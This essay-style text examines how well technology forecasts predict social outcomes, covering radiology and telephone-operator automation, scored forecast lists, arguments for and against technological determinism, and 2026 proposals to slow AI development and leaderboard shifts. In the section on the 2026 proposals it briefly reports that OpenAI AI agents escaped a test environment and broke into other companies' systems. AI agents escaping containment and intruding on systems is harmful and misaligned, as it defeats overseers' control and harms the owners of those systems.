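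Meanwhile, radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce, and partly because the population is ageing and more people have insurance. Growth of this size can offset a large saving of time. As a made-up example, suppose that reading and reporting take half of a radiologist's day and AI halves that time. Each case then needs 75% as much of the radiologist's time as before. With 25% more cases, hospitals still need about 94% of the original hours (1.25 × 0.75), so few jobs disappear.

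In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists working with AI would become more efficient. That explanation fits his prediction, but his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only as a claim about the profession.

The advice may have made the shortage slightly worse. A physician writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Training in radiology often takes five or six years, so hospitals that had stopped taking trainees in 2016 would have begun to run short of new radiologists in the early 2020s, when caseloads were growing.

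Hinton's stronger claim could still come true later than he expected. Governments can change payment rules, and hospitals or AI companies could accept liability. Seth, a radiologist at Rad AI, reports in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that some health-system leaders think AI could already replace large parts of radiology if regulations allowed it, though Seth thinks this would be premature. If insurers paid for scans that no physician had read, growing demand would no longer protect radiologists, because machines could read the extra scans. Herpfer's reassurance depends on AI not learning to do the whole job. AI systems in 2026 can do far more than the image classifiers of 2016, so the last ten years are a limited guide to the next ten.

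### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by hand and at one time made up more than half of the workforce of AT&T, the dominant telephone company. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the US network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that received the switches at different times and found that automation eliminated most operators' jobs. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a summary of the research, reports that the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators, the group studied, fell permanently by 50 to 80%.

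The outcome followed the technology closely for three reasons. Connecting calls was most of an operator's job, whereas reading images is only part of a radiologist's. AT&T owned the equipment and employed the operators, so one company could decide to replace them. And once a switch was in place, each extra call no longer needed an operator.

Because of that last difference, rising demand had opposite effects on the two jobs. More scans mean more work for radiologists as long as a physician has to read each one. For telephone operators, growth hastened automation, because automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets. Feigenbaum and Gross found that it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. A forecaster who asks whether demand will rise, but not whether each additional unit of work will still need a human, can therefore get the effect on jobs backwards.

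Even so, the replacement was slow. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began its rollout only in the late 1910s, and the process took nearly a century. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces the delay largely to how the rest of the business had developed around the operators. Almost every other activity depended on call switching, so AT&T had to adapt the company and the machines to each other, much as factory owners had to redesign their buildings for electricity. Someone who predicted in 1890 that the occupation would disappear would have been right eventually, but it first became one of the most common jobs for women.

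Automation largely determined what happened to switchboard work, but not to women's employment as a whole. A broader prediction that it would leave young women without work would have been wrong. Later cohorts were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because clerical and service work grew as switchboard work shrank. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that women already working as operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

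### Scored lists of old forecasts

Individual cases can't show how often such forecasts succeed. To measure that, researchers need a list of forecasts compiled before the results were known.

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% met that standard.

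Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, whose odds imply probabilities of roughly 17 to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list more than 83%. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but notes that some forecasts were ambiguous and that they said in the book that they were not trying to predict. The 45% also has no benchmark, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. A forecast that came true in 2005 counts as a miss.

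The list consists of technical innovations, so it can't show whether people forecast technology better than its social effects. It does suggest that some fields are easier to forecast than others. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were about communications or computers: cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. Of the four worst, two were about human hibernation, one was about nuclear explosives for mining, and one was about cheap missile defence. Albright advises looking for technologies with sustained trends, in which falling costs attract more users and more innovation. By that standard, forecasters have better grounds for predicting the direction of AI than Kahn and Wiener had for predicting hibernation.

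One successful forecast, that business use of computers would become pervasive, shows that deployment can be forecast as well as invention, since computers had to be worth buying first. But people did not always adopt what was feasible. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observes that automated grocery and department stores had become technically possible but that people did not want them.

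*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions Americans made during those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Expertise helped little, and specialists did no better in their own fields.

A worse record for forecasts of effects than for forecasts of technology supports treating outcome claims with more caution, but it doesn't prove that forecasters understand society less well than they understand technology. A predicted effect usually fails if the technology never arrives. Suppose forecasters are right about 50% of technologies and, when a technology does arrive, right about 80% of its effects. Only 40% of their predicted effects will come true (0.5 × 0.8), unless some come about in another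 way. Their forecasts of effects would then have the worse record even though they understood effects better. To separate the two kinds of error, a researcher would have to score predicted effects only for technologies that had arrived. Keynes and Hinton are useful examples because the growth Keynes predicted and the better image-reading Hinton predicted did come, but the changes they expected in working life did not.

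The scores also depend on who does the scoring. The futurist who writes Hinesight reports that he and his colleagues were right about 67% of the time, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for himself. Albright's panel judged different forecasts, so the gap between its scores and theirs doesn't measure bias. But forecasters who mark their own work have an incentive to score vague predictions generously.

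### Which forecasts people remember

Keynes, Hinton and the predictions that the internet would spread democracy are poor evidence of how often forecasters go wrong, because people remember these cases for their errors. A student who was told in 2016 to become a radiologist and did well gets little attention. Fourteen papers in one volume discuss Keynes's essay, which is best known for predicting a fifteen-hour week, although its growth forecast was bold for 1930 and has proved accurate.

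Memory can distort the record of technologies too, because a list of failed predictions leaves out unexpected successes. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees with the general impression that forecasts are too optimistic, citing underwater cities, but notes that people underestimated computers and wireless telephones.

Scoring a whole list, as Albright did, prevents the scorer from picking out the embarrassing entries, but it doesn't remove all selection. Kahn and Wiener chose what to include, and researchers later chose their list partly because the book was famous. Wise's broader collection doesn't depend on a single book, but it can contain only predictions that somebody recorded. Ordinary expectations, such as the expectation that most people would still have jobs in thirty years, were less likely to get into print, and many of them were correct.

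## Is the future of a technology fixed by what is possible and profitable?

American radiologists have kept their jobs partly because public insurance pays for a scan only if a physician does the final read. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. A determinist would say that the insurance rule can delay automation but can't prevent it. If determinism is true, a directional forecast is close to an outcome claim, because anyone who knows what is possible and profitable also knows roughly what world will result.

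Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order, whatever people choose now. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. On their view, AI that does every job is what scenario planners call a predetermined element, something that belongs in every scenario.

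Barnett and colleagues observe that separate inventors often make the same invention at about the same time, and that isolated societies arrive at similar technologies. They then argue that attempts to hold back very advantageous technologies fail. AI that replaces workers would be such a technology, so they conclude that someone will build it. They also think that full automation is desirable, which is a separate question.

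All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. An engineer with doubts about replacing workers may find it easier to join if she believes it will happen anyway. In *Technocalvinism*, a detailed reply, Drago adds that people who thought their cause inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. But a company can be certain that automation is coming and still want to hasten it or profit from it. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users, so both sides have a commercial interest, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

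### Simultaneous invention

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation.

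These cases are good evidence that individual inventors matter less than their fame suggests. Without Bell, people would still have had telephones at about the same time. But losing one inventor is very different from a government or a whole industry deciding not to proceed. The sample is also selective, because technologies that nobody pursued leave no rival patents to compare.

Simultaneous invention also does not determine who will own a technology. Bell received the telephone patent, and his company grew into AT&T, which controlled enough of the American network to decide on its own to replace its operators. In much of Europe, the state ran the telephones instead. Someone who knew in 1876 that the telephone was coming could not have predicted either arrangement from that alone.

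The form of a technology can vary as well. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) attributes the electric motors in household refrigerators to the influence of the power industry, since refrigerators can also run on gas. That difference matters little to most owners, but some differences matter more. An AI model that anyone can download and modify has different uses and dangers from an equally capable model that one company keeps on its own computers.

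The date is harder to change, if Barnett and colleagues are right about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020. This two-year gap suggests that developers had little ability to change the date. But the supply of chips also depended on what AI developers and other customers chose to buy from Nvidia.

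Drago points to earlier choices that increased interest in AI. Google published the design behind modern language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, but he doesn't show this. People often invent the same thing independently at about the same time, which suggests that others might have made these advances without decades of delay, so a difference of a few years is easier to believe.

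### Isolated societies and the wheel

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, both the Aztecs and the Spanish had street grids, irrigation, currency, kings, nobles and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues take this as evidence that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Their list also includes the number zero, which Europeans learned from Arabic mathematics rather than developing independently, but the other similarities are still striking.

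But the convergence was loose. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztecs and Maya. Drago notes that states never formed in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas. The Spanish also had ocean-going ships and steel weapons, which helped them conquer the Aztecs. A correct forecast that both continents would develop cities and kings would not have shown who would rule Mexico.

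Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians say this was because they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

Mesoamericans invented the wheel but did not adopt it widely. This is a good objection to the idea that societies adopt whatever is possible and useful, but a weaker one to the idea that they converge on the same inventions. The example of llamas adds little to the argument, since carts might not have been worthwhile on steep mountain paths even with an animal to pull them.

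Drago also cites Roman concrete and a Greek machine for astronomical calculations, both of which disappeared for many centuries. These cases show that progress isn't always steady, though people did eventually make better concrete and comparable machines, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But their claim doesn't help anyone planning for 2040 if "eventually" can mean more than a thousand years.

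### Technologies that people tried to stop

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restricted nuclear power, but they think this was easy because coal, gas and other sources could do the same job. They think the real test is a technology with no good substitute, and they give several examples of attempts at control that failed. Catholic monarchies censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread.

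In these cases, governments were trying to contain something that already existed and that others could copy. The examples are weaker evidence about whether the main producers of a technology could agree to limit it before anyone had built it. Barnett and colleagues also chose the examples and left out counterexamples. China, for instance, kept the secret of silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although silk was extremely valuable.

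Drago's better reply is that substitutes exist partly because people choose to develop them. Fossil fuels long had no competitive alternative, until governments and investors supported renewable energy through its unprofitable years. He hopes that money and talent could likewise make AI that helps workers competitive with AI that replaces them.

One weakness of the comparison with renewable energy is that employers save wages by choosing a machine that doesn't need a worker beside it, while electricity customers get the same product from a solar panel as from a coal plant. Mass production made solar panels cheaper, but it won't make an hour of human work cheaper. Countries that built solar panels also kept burning coal and oil, so renewable energy shows that a society can change the order in which it develops technologies and the mix it uses, but not that it can give up a profitable one.

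Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample. But they argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. The point about advantage is reasonable. A cloned scientist would need more than twenty years to grow up and train, so a country that bans cloning loses little in the meantime. Such a ban therefore isn't evidence that countries would give up a technology that gave them an advantage within months.

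Barnett and colleagues concede more about timing than they seem to notice. If restraint delayed full automation by one generation, most people who now have jobs would finish their careers before it arrived. Barnett and colleagues treat the delay as a detail because the end point is the same, but the delay is what matters most to someone choosing a career or writing a pension law.

Governments failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but they have had a large influence on how many states own them and what those states do with them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. Stockpiles are far below their Cold War peak, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nuclear weapons are still the strongest example for people who think a technology's future is fixed, because several countries built them despite international efforts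 to stop them.

Restraint may be harder with AI. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses no consumer products and little commercial income, but one that gave up advanced AI might lose income in almost every industry.

Drago also says that the argument for inevitability is unfalsifiable. Defenders of the argument can say that any technology people develop offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology they don't develop offered too small an advantage or hasn't had enough time. The essay is open to this criticism because it sets no deadline and no measure of advantage. But someone could test the idea by listing technologies that do not yet exist, rating the advantage each would bring, and predicting which will exist by 2050.

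Drago also notes that the essay's claim narrows from technology in general to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". The narrower claim is more plausible, but applying it to AI requires evidence that replacing workers entirely would bring such an advantage.

### From useful machines to full automation

Barnett and colleagues support that last step with an example. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room, but the person still has to be there. If a robot can do the whole job, a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. They think the same logic applies to virtually every job, and that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall behind.

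In the example, employers have a strong reason to want such robots once they are cheap and reliable. Whether using them is profitable also depends on laws about payment, tax and liability, as in radiology. Barnett and colleagues call economic incentives "unavoidable", but legislatures create many of them. Karpf (2026) makes this point about AI in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

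Competition between countries limits how much a legislature can restrict AI. A country that kept AI out of its factories might soon be poorer than its neighbours. But a country that automated its factories could probably still require human judges without falling far behind. The pressure to automate varies from job to job, and full automation would happen only if that pressure were strong enough in every job.

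Even people who are sure of full automation can be unsure what would follow. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. Barnett did not think he could predict which of these very different outcomes to expect from the technology alone.

Still, some futures are more open than others. boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, suggests that a new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder. For example, a bridge between two cities makes commuting between them more likely, but it doesn't determine who will commute or what the toll will be.

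### Laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between laws and trends helps to separate the sound part of the argument from the rest. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he criticised thinkers who believed that history follows laws and that they could use these to foretell its course. He argued that they had mistaken trends for laws.

A law states what happens whenever certain conditions hold. Farnam Street, a website, reproduces Popper's example of a thread that breaks under any weight above one pound. Anyone who knows this law and knows that such a thread is carrying two pounds can predict that it will break. A trend is only a record of something rising or falling over some period. It continues while the conditions that produce it continue, and it can stop or reverse when they change. Popper complained that people forget these conditions and then expect the trend to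 continue by itself, though he did not think trends were useless.

Calling a trend a law makes this mistake easier. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how in 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is also a trend.

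The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one takes over each time, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He calls this the "Law of Accelerating Returns". Despite the name, it is a trend, because it depends on somebody finding the next technology.

Assuming that a trend must level off on schedule is equally risky. Fisher and Severini report that Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet in 2005 and expected use to settle at around 72%. Internet use in the United States has reached about 92%.

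The computing power used to train AI models has grown quickly, but this growth also depends on certain conditions. Chips have to improve, investors have to pay for larger training runs, power companies have to supply the electricity, and governments have to permit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run costs $100 million today, that the computing power in the largest run grows fourfold every year, and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year.

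After two years: 4² ÷ 1.4² ≈ 8, so the largest run costs about $800 million.

After ten years: 4¹⁰ ÷ 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 36,000, so the largest run costs about $3.6 trillion.

A large company could pay the first bill, but the second is more than a tenth of what the United States produces in a year. A forecaster could therefore reasonably extend the trend for two years but would need a special reason, such as much cheaper chips, to extend it for ten. AI might continue to improve even if this growth slowed, because developers also find ways to get more from the same computing power.

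Law may come to have more influence on how AI develops. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a bill drafted by Anthropic that would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover far smaller startups. He assumes that the trend will continue, since a fixed threshold covers more companies only if more of them can afford training runs of that size.

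The "hard physical constraints" in Barnett and colleagues' essay are laws in Popper's sense. For example, no company can train a model without enough electricity. These laws rule out some futures but leave a great many possible. The economic incentives that are supposed to determine which one happens depend on conditions, like any trend.

### When competition leaves little choice

Scholars often use "technological determinism" as a term of criticism. MIT Technology Review said that historians and sociologists of technology now find ideas of inevitability "laughable". The political scientist Allan Dafoe disagreed. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. Someone who studies a single laboratory for a year sees engineers and managers making choices, while a study of many societies over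 centuries shows that some choices did not last.

Dafoe attributes the difference to military and economic competition. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, and some of these make a society richer or stronger in war. Rivals then have to copy them or risk poverty, conquest or dependence. Over time the surviving societies come to share the features that bring wealth and power, even if few people wanted them. This account does not require technology to have a will or logic of its own.

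Japan's history fits this explanation. Its rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, and firearms developed little there. In 1853 American warships arrived and pressed Japan to open its ports. Within a few decades the country had railways, conscription and a modern navy. Japan could do without foreign technology while isolated, but not once stronger powers could reach it. Similarly, the Aztecs had no rivals with carts until the Spanish came.

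This defence of determinism is better than Barnett and colleagues' because it suggests when determinism should hold. It should hold only when rivals are in contact, the advantage is large, and the rivals cannot bind one another to an agreement. Competition also leaves room for variety. Democracies and dictatorships have both survived in the industrial age, as have countries with large welfare states and countries with small ones.

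The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, shows why agreements matter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies it to AI companies. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for each company.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
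| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. An observer might conclude that the race was inevitable.

Now suppose a government fines any company that races, reducing its payoff by 2. Racing then gives A only 2 if B slows down and −1 if B races, so A does better by slowing down in both cases. The fine reverses the outcome without changing the technology. It works only if the government can detect and punish racing, which is much harder when the rivals are in different countries.

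Companies may also race because they expect each other to. In a variant of the dilemma, each company would prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to do so, but will race if it expects the other to race. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to build it first. An essay that persuades engineers and investors that the race can't be stopped may therefore make it harder to stop.

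### The 2026 proposals to slow AI down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the aim and said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

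In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it was time to slow AI development. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

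Amodei's November plan would put some of this into law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block the training or release of a dangerous model. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of building AI depend heavily on people's choices, and rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

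Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. So he agrees with Barnett and colleagues that powerful AI is coming, but disagrees with them about the value of delaying it. They concede that people can delay a technology but think this changes little, whereas Amodei thinks what developers do with the extra time could decide whether AI is safe.

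Sacks objects to the legal part of the plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) covers the November appeals, and Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he had told the companies to slow down by themselves, and had argued that AI developers should be disciplined by liability for defective products rather than a system of government approval. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, one that slows down voluntarily loses ground to its competitors. Liability could work like the fine, but only for harms that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for.

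Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leader has less to fear from a slowdown than a company trying to catch up, so the proposal might be sincere and still favour Anthropic. Like Sacks, Karpf treats the pace as something people can change, and he disagrees with Amodei about who should have that power.

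The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks the plan is too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much each measure would delay AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. He assumes that the waiting periods apply throughout the period of rapid progress. All his estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

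| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

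Companies have restrained themselves much less than the proposals call for. Axios reports that Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted the 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

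Anthropic's delay is evidence against the strictest determinism, since the company chose to give up some time despite intense competition. But it is not evidence that restraint can succeed across the industry, because Congress has not passed Amodei's plan and no rival has yet had to obey a limit that would make it lose the lead. A real test would come if a binding rule required a company to hold back a stronger model it had ready, and its competitors, including those in China, waited too.

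## Can a capability forecast tell us who wins, who governs and what people value?

Karpf objected to Anthropic's proposed slowdown partly because Anthropic was winning the race, but a lead in AI can be brief. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into one score, placed OpenAI's best model level with Anthropic's (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Seven weeks later, a Google model had overtaken both. Someone could have correctly predicted that the scores would keep rising without being able to know which company would lead.

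### DeepSeek and the American lead

Events had also cast doubt on claims about which country would lead. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had first shown o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, and estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded research, staff and earlier experiments, but it was still far less than most people expected.

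R1 fitted the forecast that AI would improve and contradicted the claim that nobody outside the United States could come close, but it did not put China in the lead. In late October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best model from a developer that publishes its weights, and it was still 12 points behind the leading American model on Artificial Analysis's index.

Investors also misjudged who would lose. On 27 January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Many investors reasoned that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales. But cheaper AI can lead people to use more of it, and by July Nvidia was worth over $4 trillion, well above its value before the fall.

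### Changes at the top in October and November 2026

On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led, and Google trailed by eight points. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google first. By 17 November Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI second. A day later Google released another model, which came third according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

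| Best score | 27 October | 28 October | 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 58 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 57 | 57 | 62 |
| Google | 50 | 59 | 61 |

The lead changed hands twice in three weeks, although no company's best score fell. Google's position had swung even more over the year. It had led an earlier version of the index by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that by early September Google's best model ranked tenth, its next flagship was months late, and many people in the industry doubted that it could catch up. Google was in first place eight weeks later.

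The ranking also depends on the tests. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points each. Under the new tests in October, Argon was seven points behind. Six models came first on at least one of the nine separate tests.

Most customers may not choose the model with the highest score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model's cost as $26.54 per task, about four times that of Google's Neon, which scored four points lower. A company processing thousands of invoices may prefer the cheaper model, while a laboratory with one hard problem may pay for the higher-scoring one. So a forecast of who wins must first specify a measure, such as test scores, revenue or profit.

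### A new leader is not a new market

The same three companies held the top three places in both October and November. A few companies can dominate a market even if the leader keeps changing.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Suppose three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market:

50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800

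American competition authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares, and they call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If three companies hold 50%, 30% and 20%, the total is 3,800, and it stays the same if they swap places. If the leader keeps its 50% and ten small companies share the rest equally, the total falls to 2,750 (50² + 10 × 5²). A forecast that Google will overtake Anthropic is therefore a different claim from a forecast that AI will stay in the hands of a few companies, and evidence for one may not support the other.

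The usual argument that concentration will last starts from the cost of computing power. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $448 billion in capital projects in 2025. Their survey asked about a federal "Manhattan Project for AI" costing 0.4% of US economic output a year, or about $120 billion. Even that programme would spend little more than a quarter of what the five companies invested, although not all of their investment went to AI.

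Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on that list. Both have relied on larger companies for much of their computing power, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. High costs may therefore protect data centre owners better than model developers. Forecasters who predict concentration should specify which of these businesses they mean.

AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead harder to close. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B when it builds an AI that doubles the speed of its research. B reaches the same point six months later, but by then A has made progress that would previously have taken it a year. The gap in ability has doubled, even though B is still six months behind. If each improvement speeds up the next, the gap keeps growing. This assumes that B can't buy, copy or steal A's system in the meantime, and that progress depends more on research speed than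 on other limits, such as the supply of chips.

Google's recovery shows that no runaway lead had appeared among released models by late 2026. It is weaker evidence about the unreleased models that companies use internally, which matter most for this argument. A company could use its best system to improve the next one for months before outsiders tested either.

The main argument against lasting concentration is that other developers copy leading models and publish their own. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models, reported in August that the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B had scored one point less than an open-weight model with 28 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers). A smaller model needs less hardware, so more organisations can run it themselves. If nearly equal models are free to download, a developer can't charge much for its own.

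Whether open-weight models nearly match the leader depends, again, on the tests. Under the old version of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind. Under the new version the gap was 12 points, but that counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best model that people could download was 26 points behind. Most of the new index relies on questions or answers that the testers keep private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the tests. That may explain part of the wider gap, and the new tests also include harder scientific work. A model that is 26 points behind can still be good enough to sort email, so open models could take over routine work while a few companies keep the most difficult work.

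Prices have also fallen quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cheaper model came within a point of its flagship at less than a quarter of the cost per task. In November OpenAI cut the flagship's price by 20%. These cuts suggest that customers as well as developers are getting some of the gains, but they don't show that the market is becoming more competitive. Google launched two of its new models at half price. A rich company can afford such discounts for longer than a small one, so low prices could eventually leave fewer competitors.

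The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a prediction that the lead will keep changing in the near future better than it supports any prediction about market structure. A forecaster of market structure would want to know how easily customers switch suppliers, whether developers profit at current prices, and whether competition authorities will block mergers.

Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario describes what AI can do, but leaves open how people will share the gains. In this scenario, the AI experts expect faster growth in the late 2040s than the economists do, but a lower income for the typical American household in 2050. They expect $95,000, adjusted for inflation, compared with the economists' $100,000, because they expect only 40% of output to go to workers, while the economists expect 45%. Both groups expect incomes to rise from the 2023 level of $80,610.

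### The internet and Chinese censorship

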